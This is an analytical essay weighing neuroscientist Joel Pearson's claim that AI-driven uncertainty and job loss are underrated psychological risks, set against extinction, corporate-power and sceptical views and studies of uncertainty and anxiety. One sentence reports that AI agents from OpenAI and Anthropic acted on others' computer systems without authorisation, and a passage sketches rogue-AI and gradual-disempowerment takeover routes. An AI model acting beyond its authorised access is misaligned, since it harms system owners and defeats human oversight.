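# Joel Pearson's argument that AI's psychological disruption is an underrated risk

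## What Pearson argues and what he proposes

Joel Pearson, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, argues that the psychological disruption AI brings is an underrated risk. He means people's anxiety about a future they cannot predict, and the loss of purpose and identity that may follow when machines take over their work. He thinks most of the attention goes to model safety (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) and extinction risk (the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people). He does not dismiss either, but he complains that governments and companies that plan for the machines have no plan for the people. He has made this case in talks and interviews, not in a research paper, and its emphasis shifted between 2024 and 2026.

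According to *He spent 20 years studying the mind then AI changed everything*, a 2026 profile in Money magazine, Pearson moved through architecture, science, fine arts and filmmaking before a doctorate. He then spent two decades on subjects that many scientists thought too subjective to measure, including mental imagery (the pictures people form in the mind's eye), aphantasia (the inability to form them) and intuition. He published a popular book on intuition, *The Intuition Toolkit*, in 2024. When ChatGPT appeared, he expected a well-known psychologist to explain what it would do to people. Journalists instead went to computer scientists, who in his view know little about human behaviour, so he took up the subject himself. He calls himself a "neurofuturist", someone who uses neuroscience and psychology to predict technology's effects on people.

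At a public panel in September 2025 (UNSW Centre for Ideas, *Karen Hao*, 2025), Pearson acknowledged that AI is moving too quickly for scientists to do the research first. Much of what he says about AI is therefore forecasting by an expert in a neighbouring field.

He also has a stake in the remedy he recommends. UNSW lists him as Deputy Director of Human Readiness at its AI Institute and describes his work preparing corporate leaders for AI. He runs MindX, a consultancy that helps companies such as Samsung, Pixar and Google fit their products to how people think, according to the notes for the podcast *"A.I. for Humans" with Prof. Joel Pearson* (2025). The bureau Celebrity Speakers offers his keynotes on change and uncertainty under headings like *The everything disruption*. These interests are a reason to look for support from people who do not sell advice on change, though they do not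 make him wrong. He has described the conflict himself. In *Is AI making our brains lazier?*, a March 2026 interview with the Australian public broadcaster ABC, he said he had started moving into helping firms adopt AI, then pulled back when he realised that such work would speed up job losses.

### The argument, step by step

Pearson argues that AI is making intelligence cheap and plentiful, and that people are wrong to treat it as one more piece of software. He compares this to the mistake people made with electricity, which they first saw as a better candle, not foreseeing the motors, refrigerators and cinemas that followed. Because jobs, schools, companies and most relationships depend on intelligence, he expects disruption in all of them, which he calls the "everything disruption". In June 2026, at UNSW Centre for Ideas' *Human vs Machine*, he called it the biggest change event in human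 history, much bigger than the agricultural revolution.

Pearson also argues that AI is advancing too fast for human intuition to follow. He says its speed and capacity double every four to seven months, depending on the measure, and compares this growth to folding a sheet of paper, which after 42 folds would be thick enough to reach the Moon. People expect change to be linear, so it keeps surprising them. Yet he also says the bottleneck is human, because companies have not worked out how to use the AI they already have and would need years to do so even if all progress stopped today. These claims are in tension, since if slow adoption sets the pace, the doubling of AI's abilities is a poor guide to how fast an accountant's or a teacher's life will change. His argument does not depend on exponential growth, however, because it requires only that people cannot plan for what is coming and had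 no say in it. Pearson stresses the lack of say as much as the inability to plan, since he thinks people cope worst with change that others impose on them.

He then turns to the mind, arguing that being unable to predict the future is itself a threat that puts people and almost all other animals into an anxious, fight-or-flight state. Experiments on uncertainty can test that claim, but his own evidence that AI is having this effect is mostly anecdotal. He told the ABC in March 2026 that students had queued after his talks, some of them in tears, asking why they should start a degree when AI would be doing the job by the time they finished. The story does not quite illustrate his point, because a student who is convinced that the job will disappear is reacting to an expected loss rather than to uncertainty. Exercises in living with uncertainty will not do much for a student who is right to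 expect that loss.

In the fourth step, Pearson considers what would happen if AI took most jobs and governments paid everyone a universal basic income, a regular sum with no conditions. He thinks this would resemble mass early retirement, which he regards as bad for health, because money does not replace purpose or competition. He would rather see people own small ventures in which AI and robots do much of the labour, and he advises students to practise thinking like owners.

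The last step in Pearson's argument is that this distress becomes a problem for society. He argues that unemployment, anxiety, depression and substance abuse worsen one another, and he has an unpublished model of how they might spiral. In his account, frightened people then change their votes, turn to conspiracy theories and become easier for outsiders to influence, which he considers a national security threat.

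The later steps of Pearson's argument depend on a forecast of large job losses that he does not hold firmly. Anxiety about AI can spread while nearly everyone keeps a job, but a national crisis of purpose requires very large job losses. At the 2025 panel he cited predicted job losses ranging from 5% to 60%. In June 2026 he imagined unemployment climbing through 5, 6 and 7%, said he did not know whether it would pass 10%, and noted that others predict 30 to 50%. The risk of mass purposelessness ranges from remote at the low end of these forecasts to serious at the high end.

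Pearson has three other worries that are separate from this chain. AI companions offer relationships without friction or compromise, and he fears that young people will take them as the model for human ones. Deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images or recordings, keep influencing viewers who know they are false, and they reduce trust in everything else. He also says that leaving one's thinking to AI weakens the habit of thinking hard. These harms come from using AI products or encountering their output, whereas his main argument is about change itself and would apply even to someone who never used a chatbot. Most of what the ABC reported of his views in 2024 concerned companions and deepfakes. By September 2025 he was calling change "the elephant in the room", and in June 2026 he named change and uncertainty as the two pillars of his case.

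### Three claims inside "underrated"

Pearson has said something in support of three different reasons for calling AI's psychological disruption underrated: people neglect it, they think it lies in the future when it has already arrived, and it is bigger than the risks they fear more. Any one of these claims could be wrong without the others being wrong.

Pearson's most constant theme is that AI's psychological effects are being neglected. In ABC's *Artificial intelligence has psychological impacts our brains might not be ready for*, an article based on his 2024 interview, he said he pressed the psychological side "because I don't see anyone else talking about it". He told the podcast The Inner Chief (2025) that he did not see governments preparing for large job losses, and said at the panel that September that technology companies were not really listening. In March 2026 he described attending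 AI for Good, a United Nations event in Geneva, the year before. He said the countries that presented their AI plans there talked about governance and model safety, and none mentioned the psychological side.

That is one participant's recollection of one meeting, but his own country's policy fits it fairly well. Pollock (2025), in *National AI Plan introduced by govt, industry supportive of roadmap*, summarises the three goals of the Australian Government's *National AI Plan*, released in December 2025, as attracting investment, spreading skills and adoption, and keeping Australians safe. Help with anxiety or lost purpose is not a headline aim, although the training in the second goal overlaps with what Pearson wants. The claim that nobody else is talking about the subject has become less accurate, and by 2026 it fits governments better than researchers. A 2026 research study, *Building a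 Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, asked experts which emotional and cognitive capacities people will need and what coping strategies to teach. One reply came from a Columbia Business School director, McGrath (2026), in *No amount of individual resilience can compensate for a system structurally tilted*, whose title challenges any plan that relies on teaching people to cope.

Pearson has varied in how strongly he claims that AI is already causing psychological harm. In 2024 he said that AI was already changing people's mental health "in ways that are really bad for us", and pointed to users of the companion app Replika who were devastated when its maker toned down their chatbots' erotic features. In September 2025 he said uncertainty was "crushing people". In March 2026 he said more cautiously that anxiety was going up "a little bit", but in June he spoke of an "uncertainty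 pandemic". At the June talk he asked who was kept awake at night by uncertainty about AI, and saw one or two hands. A show of hands proves nothing either way, but "pandemic" suggests a much larger response. His June argument also blurs disruption with illness. He said the disruption of jobs and relationships had been under way "for a year or two", but he did not present the population data needed to show whether it has made people ill.

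The boldest claim, that the psychological harm is larger than the feared catastrophes, has the least support in Pearson's own words. The title of ABC's *Scarier than killer robots* (2024) is the programme's wording, and the statement that he finds the psychological effects "more significant" than killer robots is the ABC journalist's paraphrase. In the same article, Pearson hoped that his warnings would prove less catastrophic than he was making out. In March 2026 he granted that governance and model safety were perhaps the "pointy bits" of the problem. He gave his fullest statement that June, when he called extinction a hypothesis with a "nonzero probability" that relies on projecting human and animal traits onto AI. He said people should "absolutely" pay attention to it, but that it should not be "front and centre at this moment in time" because other disruption has already begun.

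Pearson ranks these risks by timing. He gives no probability for extinction and no estimate of how many people AI-driven change will harm, and comparing the risks by size would require both. Some of the publicity around him goes further. The official description of his TEDxSydney talk, reproduced by Celebrity Speakers, says governments and corporations are racing to build AI safety and governance while almost none are building "the only plan that actually matters". Recall's AI-generated summary of the same talk, *AI is disrupting everything. Here's the human change plan* (2026), says he calls for resources to move from possible future events to present ones. The wording is the software's, but if it is accurate, he wants to redirect existing resources as well as add a new concern.

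Pearson expects an eventual "AI utopia" with cures for diseases and answers to climate change, perhaps ten to twenty years away. He describes the period before it as a dark valley and calls for a bridge wide and strong enough to carry eight billion people across. He adds that even welcome change can wreck lives, citing lottery winners who came to regret their luck. His optimism about the outcome also gives him a reason to treat the transition as the main problem, which someone who doubts that the outcome will be safe doesn't have.

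### A change plan for a whole country

Pearson proposes change management, the methods by which organisations inform, involve and support people through a planned change. In the usual models, as he describes them, managers explain why the change is happening, help people overcome their resistance, let them try things out, and repeat the new practice until it feels normal. He wants a version for AI that works for a family, a company or a nation.

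At the 2025 panel, Pearson said that if he were in government he would begin with advertising, to give everyone the same basic picture of what AI is and is not. Wider AI literacy would follow, then trial use, then a commitment to some roadmap. He thought Australia could lead the world in such models and export them. In June 2026 he added that AI brings repeated change, so the plan must run in cycles, unlike ordinary change management, which takes a company from one state to another before things settle. He also said that AI puts more strain on people, so the plan needs more mental health support, including "psychological toolkits" of calming and coping exercises, free for everyone to use.

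Pearson told the ABC in March 2026 that he and his colleagues had written a national plan of this kind. Celebrity Speakers mentions his work on a "National AI Readiness Plan" and a manifesto on work and education. Neither text appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell what the plan would cost, who would run it, or how anyone would know whether it worked.

### Where the 600% comes from

Pearson relies on one figure as evidence that change management works. He told the 2025 panel that companies with change management are 600% more likely to come through a change successfully. He repeated the figure that December on Ross Dawson's podcast, in the episode *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition* (2025), when comparing a company that had help with one that didn't. He added that "the same logic should hold" for a family or a whole nation.

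He named no source on either occasion. The most likely source is Prosci, an American firm that researches change management and sells its own method. Prosci (2014) announced that projects are six times more likely to meet their objectives when organisations manage the people side of change effectively, based on a survey of 822 "change leaders" in 63 countries and its earlier research. The firm had made the same claim two years earlier in *New Study of 650 Organizations Reveals Success Factors During Change*. Strictly, six times as likely means 500% more likely, but the ratio also varies between Prosci's publications. Prosci (2007) reported success for 88% of projects with excellent change management and 17% of those with poor change management, a ratio of about five. Prosci's February 2026 brochure, *Can You Afford For Your Change To Fail*, gives 93% and 15%, a ratio of about six. Slides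 credited to Prosci on the North Dakota state government's website give 88% and 13%, with the ratio rounded up to seven.

All these figures compare excellent change management with poor change management, whereas Pearson compares a company that gets help with one that gets none. The figures also come from people who run such projects, and who seem to have reported both how good the change management was and whether the project succeeded. Anyone whose project went well is tempted to remember its management as excellent. Well-funded, competent firms probably also do better on both counts. Prosci's *Research Process* says the firm finds its respondents through online outlets and among the 90,000 members of its own learning centre, who are unlikely to be sceptical of change management. *Results Delivery Busting 3 Common Change Management Myths*, from the rival consultancy Bain, reports that only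 12% of major change efforts meet their goals. The two firms count different projects and judge them by different standards, so neither figure refutes the other, but a success rate that varies this much with how it is measured is a poor basis for national policy.

Pearson wants people to keep their wellbeing and sense of purpose, and the Prosci comparison measures neither, even if its ratio is sound. In these surveys a project succeeds when it meets the organisation's objectives, so a restructuring that removed a third of the staff on schedule could count as a success, however the staff felt about it.

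Applying change management to a whole country is harder still. A company's managers choose the change, can say what it is for, and know roughly when it will end. No Australian government chose the AI transition, whose leading developers are American and Chinese, and none can describe the end state. Pearson himself says that existing frameworks suit one-off changes, which is a reason to doubt that their success rates would carry over to a change that never settles. Companies already struggle with continual change. SHRM's *How to Avoid Common Mistakes in Change Management* quotes Prosci's research director, who says that 73% of surveyed change leaders put their organisations near, at or past the point where they can absorb no more change, up from 59% a decade earlier. A manager may also treat resistance as an obstacle, but in a democracy it can be a considered objection to the change itself,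 as some of Pearson's fellow panellists would insist.

Parts of the proposal do not depend on the number. Clear information, a chance to try the tools and easy access to support are sensible and fairly cheap, and a government could test them before adopting them nationally. For example, it could offer the programme to graduates entering law or accounting in one state, then compare their anxiety and prospects a year later with those of graduates elsewhere.

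## Views that rank the risks differently

A change programme that passed such a test would deserve funding, but Pearson would still have to show that it should come before other work on AI. Some researchers would put the risk of extinction first, others would put the power of AI companies first, and sceptics think the alarm is overdone.

### Extinction first

People who put extinction first argue that the loss would be total and irreversible. A society can treat anxious people, retrain those who lose their jobs and reverse a bad policy, but no one would survive extinction to learn from the mistake. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to critics who think extinction gets too much attention, refers to the principle that the bigger the possible loss, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously.

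David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila lab, has used this argument against programmes like Pearson's. When a survey asked experts how people could become resilient to AI, Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, objected that the question assumed humans would still exist. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years, thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful systems. He adds that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". That goes too far, because ten years of relief from anxiety would benefit the people who lived through them, whatever happened afterwards. But his ranking doesn't depend on that claim, because the size and probability of the loss are enough to justify it.

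Pearson replies that he would not put extinction "front and centre" while other disruption is already under way. But a catastrophe has to be prevented before it starts, so a later harm can still need earlier work. Some loss of control has also already occurred. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had acted on other people's computer systems in ways nobody had authorised. Those incidents were far from catastrophic and don't show how likely extinction is, but they make it harder to treat the danger as pure speculation.

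Krueger describes a sudden route to extinction, in which an AI system goes rogue, and a slow one, "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose their place in the economy and their influence over decisions. Pearson's crisis of purpose could be an early stage of that slower process.

A simple sum shows how small a probability of extinction would match a large psychological harm. **This is an illustration with invented inputs, not a forecast.** Suppose that AI gave 5% of people moderate anxiety for ten years. Health researchers compare such losses using disability weights, which run from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (a loss equal to death). Santomauro, Purcell and colleagues (2023), in *Grading disorder severity and averted burden by access to treatment*, use a weight of 0.133 for moderate anxiety, with an uncertainty range of 0.091 to 0.186. Spread over the whole population, the loss is:

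0.05 × 0.133 × 10 years ≈ 0.067 healthy years per person

If people have 40 years left to live on average, immediate extinction costs each of them 40 years. The two expected losses are equal when the probability of extinction is:

0.067 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.17%, or about one in 600

Different inputs change the break-even point, though it stays low:

| Harm assumed | Extinction probability with the same expected loss |
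|---|---|
| 5% of people, moderate anxiety, ten years | 0.17% |
| The same, using either end of the weight's range | 0.11% to 0.23% |
| The same, if extinction is 20 years off and costs each person 20 years | 0.33% |
| 5% of people, severe anxiety (weight 0.523), ten years | 0.65% |
| 50% of people, moderate anxiety, ten years | 1.7% |

Many specialists' estimates are higher than all of these. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. The University of Queensland (2026) reports estimates of 2% to 25% from AI researchers and company chiefs, but for catastrophe, a broader category. All of these figures are opinions about something that has never happened. A reader who puts the chance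 at one in 10,000 can use the same calculation to rank anxiety first, so the dispute is mostly over the probability.

The sum also counts only the years that people now alive would lose. Anyone who thinks it matters that later generations would never exist will regard extinction as far worse. But the sum leaves out some harms from psychological disruption too. Disability weights measure ill health, so it doesn't count people who lose their sense of purpose without becoming ill, or any political instability that widespread distress might cause.

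Another omitted consideration helps Pearson's case more: extra effort can do more good on a smaller problem, and anxiety responds to existing treatments. Santomauro and colleagues estimate that current treatment averts 12.5% of the global burden of anxiety disorders, and that giving everyone who has one the best available treatment would avert 71%. If the same share applied in the illustration, full treatment would save about 0.047 healthy years per person. To match that, safety work would have to cut the probability of extinction by about 0.12 percentage points, and nobody knows how to measure whether it has.

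Pearson could use this argument to defend his priorities, but therapy may help people whose jobs really are at risk less than it helps patients in ordinary trials. The figures also support clinics, but they don't show whether national change management works.

Some policies would help reduce both catastrophic risk and psychological disruption. The University of Queensland reports that 80% of Australians would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Such a delay would probably also slow the changes to work that worry Pearson and give people more time to prepare for them.

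### Corporate power and weak law

Even over the next few years, the period Pearson stresses, specialists worry about many other AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use, which includes some of Pearson's concerns about handing over one's thinking, came eighth, and only twentieth when experts rated severity. The experts hardly agreed on an order, since no risk was chosen by much more than a quarter of them, but concentrated power has a good claim to a place near the top.

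Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, argued for that priority on the September 2025 panel with Pearson. She compares companies like OpenAI to empires. She says they take data and creative work that belong to others, exploit labour, and hire so many researchers that independent knowledge of AI suffers. She says they also justify their power by warning that a worse empire will win if they hold back. She regards both the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction as beliefs that make this power look necessary.

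Hao also reports psychological harm, but harm that someone could be held responsible for. She told the UNSW Centre for Ideas audience about Kenyan workers whom OpenAI had contracted to label violent and sexual text for a safety filter. One man spent eight hours a day reading sexual content. He became withdrawn and anxious, could not explain the job to his family, and came home one day to find that his wife and stepdaughter had left. Breathing exercises might have eased his symptoms, but better working conditions could have prevented them. Hao similarly argues that companies choose to build AI that replaces workers, and could instead build smaller systems for specific problems.

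Mimi Zou, a legal scholar at UNSW, said on the same panel that AI poses everyday risks as well as "sci-fi" existential ones, and that promises of productivity and growth were outweighing concern about the everyday ones. Australia had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and then let them stall. Zou wanted the government to revive them and lawyers, in the meantime, to use existing human rights, discrimination, labour and environmental law against companies. She doubted that this would be enough, because existing law does not require companies to disclose how their algorithms work.

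Pearson agrees with much of this. At the panel he supported regulating deepfakes and taking more care before releasing AI companions. In *Joel Pearson on putting human first, 5 rules for intuition*, recorded that December, he said that a handful of companies and countries, rather than ordinary people, design AI. But he described his own mission as helping people get ready "rather than trying to influence the tech companies", and left influencing them to groups such as the Center for Humane Technology. He would also like AI companies to hire many more psychologists and neuroscientists.

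That division of labour is reasonable, but Pearson's own theory gives him a reason to care more about power. If people cope worst with change they cannot control, a union agreement, a court case or a vote on a local data centre could reduce distress by giving them some control. A plan that only teaches people to adapt does not address their lack of control. One member of the audience tried to combine the two approaches in Intersticia's *AI* (2025), which takes up Pearson's challenge to prepare Australia. It proposes digital training for public servants and a tax on technology companies' profits to support people through the transition.

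Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who chaired the panel, raised a different objection. When Pearson asked what Sydney would look like with half the jobs gone, Walsh said such talk would itself make people anxious and told him, "Don't say, 'half the jobs gone!'" Pearson answered that he did not want to make people anxious but thought they should consider the human side. He had defended himself more fully in his 2024 ABC interview, saying that raising the alarm now could prevent suffering later.

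Some evidence supports Walsh's objection. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people as part of research into how to mobilise the public. They argue that concern about AI rises when messages address harms close to home, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, which are Pearson's main subjects. Concern is not clinical anxiety, and a warning may be worth the worry if it leads people to do something useful. But "half the jobs gone" is near the top of the range of forecasts Pearson cites, and he presents it to audiences who can do little about it. He could also make his case with the lower forecasts.

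Walsh closed the evening by saying that AI is "just a tool" and that people still choose how far to let it into their lives. Pearson had rejected that description the year before, telling the ABC that AI cannot be compared to tools, the printing press or computers. The disagreement is partly about who gets to choose how much to use AI. Hao said she uses no generative AI in her work because readers come to her for her own reporting. Pearson asked whether that advantage would last another year or two, and she said it would last indefinitely. A well-known author can make that choice more easily than a junior employee whose firm has already bought the software.

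### Whether the alarm is exaggerated

Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, has described what she calls the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics. A new technology alarms parents and politicians, who turn to scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, and by the time they have good evidence, public worry has moved on to the next technology. In one of her examples, an American paediatrician reported in 1941 that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

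This history is a reason to discount confident early claims, including Pearson's talk of an "uncertainty pandemic". It also bears on his favourite precedent, social media, which he presents as a disaster for young people's mental health that experts might have foreseen. Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in 2019 that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. That average could hide serious harm to a minority, but it makes social media a less certain warning than Pearson suggests.

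However, the latest alarm could still be justified even if earlier ones were false. Orben's main complaint, which Pearson shares, is that research arrives too late. Pearson's solution is to forecast from what psychologists already know. Forecasts made without data can feed a panic as easily as prevent one, so they need measurements that could prove them wrong.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a different case for calm in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They argue that AI methods improve faster than developers can turn them into useful products, and that people and organisations are slower still to change how they work. Factories, for instance, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners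 had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work around them. On this view, new AI models can appear every few months while most jobs change gradually.

Pearson also thinks that organisations are the bottleneck, and said at the 2025 panel that bringing in AI often means changing a whole company. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he cites electricity, but to show how far a technology can reach rather than how long that takes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions have time to adapt and to steer the technology, whereas Pearson concludes that people need organised help now.

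If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, sudden mass unemployment is unlikely, and so is the national crisis of purpose that comes later in Pearson's argument. His point about uncertainty is weakened less, because gradual change gives workers time to retrain or retire but can also leave them wondering for fifteen years whether their jobs will last.

### Others who share the concern

Pearson's 2024 remark that he saw nobody else talking about AI's psychological effects was too strong. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, had published an essay on a closely related danger the year before, and Fortune (2023) carried it that July. In the version Scientific American reprinted as *AI Is an Existential Threat*, he argues that the threat is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He predicts that people who let algorithms decide whom to hire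 or what to watch will get worse at judging for themselves, that recommendation systems will leave less room for happy accidents, and that students who no longer write essays will lose practice in critical thinking. He says humanity would survive, but in a diminished form.

Eisikovits and Pearson both worry about what AI does to people's sense of themselves, but about different harms. Pearson's anxious graduate knows that something is wrong, whereas someone who has slowly lost the habit of judgement may feel content, so a survey of distress would miss the harm that Eisikovits describes. Eisikovits's dismissal of catastrophe also looks weaker now. He argued that AI could not plan complex tasks and lacked the access to do great damage, but AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own.

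By 2026 the concern had spread much further. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran the survey that Krueger objected to, and 386 experts replied. The center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure* (2026) reports that 45% expected people to be only a little resilient, or not at all, in adjusting to AI's role in everyday life. In their essays, the experts worried most about people losing control over their own decisions. Many also feared "identity upheaval" and a sense of irrelevance among people who lose meaningful work, which is very close to Pearson's argument. Others were more hopeful, including Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, who predicted that humanity's "remarkable coping capabilities" would make this its finest moment.

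These percentages describe the people who answered, not experts in general. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026) explains that the organisers invited more than 4,000 people, did not choose them at random, and let them pass the link on. The essay question also encouraged worried answers by focusing on vulnerabilities and coping. The survey asked how well people would develop "comfort with uncertainty" and a "sense of self and purpose", the two capacities closest to Pearson's case, but the centre left those results out of its report.

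Most of the experts wanted institutions to change first, through measures such as safety audits, legal liability and a right to contest automated decisions, because they thought individual grit would not be enough. Pearson's national plan is also an institutional response, but as he describes it, it mainly offers individuals information, practice and coping tools.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

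Eisikovits wrote that fanciful anxieties about an AI cataclysm obscure its subtler costs, and Pearson's complaint that psychological harms are neglected relies on a similar idea. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's other harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's risks and benefits.

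The catastrophe headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

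Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people forget bias, misinformation and job losses. It is weaker evidence about Pearson's subject, because the immediate harms they emphasise do not include anxiety or lost purpose. Reading five headlines on one occasion may also affect people differently from years of news coverage.

The experiments do not show how governments and funders behave. A person can worry about a second risk without worrying less about the first, but a minister with one budget and one bill before parliament has to choose. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the research, treats the claim of distraction as refuted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more cautiously accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding,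 expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who blame extinction talk for the neglect of other harms also have to show that it caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk drew hype and investment to AI, and offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT produced both the investment and the fear.

The headline goals of Australia's *National AI Plan* leave out psychological effects, though a government could address them under the goal of keeping Australians safe. The plan's emphasis on investment and adoption fits Zou's view that the promise of economic growth is what pushes AI's harms down the agenda. The plan does not suggest that fear of extinction is the main concern competing with psychological effects for attention.

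## Does uncertainty affect the brain as Pearson says?

Whether a government plan should cover psychological effects depends partly on whether uncertainty harms people as Pearson describes. In his June 2026 talk for UNSW Centre for Ideas, he said that being unable to predict the future is "like a venomous snake slithering by". He said uncertainty triggers the brain's fear circuits, including the amygdala, a small cluster of cells on each side of the brain that helps detect threats. He said this happens in all animals, though in March he had told the ABC "almost all".

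Both times, Pearson appealed to neuroscience and psychology in general and named no study. Researchers have tested the idea, but most of their experiments involve something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, so those experiments cannot show whether uncertainty is upsetting by itself.

### Irregular beeps and hidden snakes

*Uncertainty and Anticipation in Anxiety*, a review by Grupe and Nitschke (2013), describes an experiment that avoids this problem. Researchers played harmless beeps to mice and people, either at even intervals or at irregular ones with the same average rate. Cells in the mice's amygdalas soon responded less to the even beeps but kept responding to the irregular ones. Mice that heard the irregular beeps spent less time in the exposed arms of a raised maze, a standard sign of anxiety in rodents. Mice also began to avoid a chamber they had liked when irregular beeps played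 in it. Brain scans of 20 people showed more amygdala activity during the irregular beeps, and this activity lasted for the full minute of sound.

This is the best support for Pearson's claim, because nothing bad ever followed the beeps. However, when the researchers asked another 40 people which sequence was more unpleasant, only 23 chose the irregular one, close to the 20 expected by chance. Irregular beeps did affect behaviour by making people pay more attention to angry faces, but many people do not find this effect unpleasant, so it is very different from the effect of meeting a snake.

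Uncertainty has a clearer effect when people expect pain. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 45 healthy young adults played a computer game. In each of 320 rounds, they saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was underneath. If there was a snake, they received a painful shock to the left hand. A correct guess earned five pence but did not prevent the shock. The chance of a snake under a given rock ranged from 10% to 90% and changed every 26 to 38 rounds without warning, so players had to keep learning.

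Players rated their stress 65 times during the game. The researchers also measured the width of 22 players' pupils and how well 37 players' skin conducted electricity, which increases with sweating. Saliva samples from a smaller group confirmed that the shocks raised cortisol, a stress hormone. The researchers used each player's guesses to estimate how likely that player thought a shock was at each moment. Stress ratings, skin conductance and pupil width all rose with the player's uncertainty about the next outcome, which is greatest when a shock seems as likely as not.

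The researchers measured this uncertainty as a variance, the average squared distance between an outcome and its expected value. If a snake counts as 1, no snake counts as 0 and the chance of a snake is p, then the expected value is p and the variance is:

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| Chance of a shock | Uncertainty, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
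| 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 |

An even chance is therefore almost three times as uncertain as a 90% chance, and waiting for a near-certain shock can be less stressful than waiting for one that may never come. Other experiments support this. In one that Grupe and Nitschke describe, people startled more after a signal that preceded a shock 20% or 60% of the time than after a signal that always preceded one.

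The formula does not capture everything that makes people stressed. It gives the same uncertainty for a 10% and a 90% chance of a shock, but a player facing the 90% chance can expect nine times as many shocks, and players' stress also rose with the number of recent shocks. Of the four explanations of stress that the researchers compared, this kind of uncertainty fitted best overall, but it was the best explanation for only an estimated 41% of players.

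Uncertainty can fall while expected harm rises. An accountant who raises her estimate of the chance of losing her job from 10% to 50% becomes much more uncertain. If she later raises it to 90%, she is less uncertain but expects more harm. Grupe and Nitschke describe a theory that connects anxiety with uncertainty about bad events, and depression with the belief that they are unavoidable. On this theory, the students who told Pearson that AI would take their future jobs may be closer to hopelessness than to anxiety.

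Stress may also be useful. The players whose stress followed their uncertainty most closely tended to guess better, with a correlation of 0.37 when stress was measured by their own ratings and 0.62 when it was measured by their pupils. These correlations fit the idea that stress helps people learn in dangerous surroundings, though they do not prove that it improved the players' guesses. Pearson partly agrees, since he told his June audience that moderate short-term stress improves performance.

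### How waiting turns into anxiety

Grupe and Nitschke's explanation of anxiety starts from the idea that prediction lets people prepare efficiently, because they know what is coming and when. Without that knowledge, people must either risk preparing too little or spend effort on dangers that may never arrive.

Suppose the accountant hears that her firm is testing an AI system. Some concern is reasonable, but Grupe and Nitschke identify five processes that can turn it into lasting anxiety. She may overestimate how likely she is to lose her job, or how bad losing it would be. She may watch for danger so closely that a cancelled meeting looks like a warning. She may fail to learn from signs of safety, such as the firm hiring another accountant. She may avoid asking her manager about the plans, and so never discover that her fears are wrong. Finally, the uncertainty itself may keep her tense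 and awake. If she keeps her job, she may conclude that worrying protected her, which makes her more likely to worry next time.

Grupe and Nitschke built this model to explain anxiety disorders, and they say it is unclear whether the brain differences they describe cause those disorders. According to *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect*, the model also does not directly explain why uncertainty causes anxiety.

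Part of the answer may be that a threat becomes more pressing the longer people wait for it. If a shock is equally likely to come in any one of the next ten seconds, the chance that it comes in the first second is one in ten. After nine seconds without a shock, it is certain to come in the tenth. Statisticians call the chance that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet, the hazard rate. In *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance*, Holley, Varga and colleagues (2024) varied the timing of an uncertain threat and found that a higher hazard rate made people more anxious and more likely to give up rewards to avoid the threat. An employee whose firm has promised to announce redundancies by Friday is in a similar position on Thursday, but someone with a general fear of AI has no such deadline.

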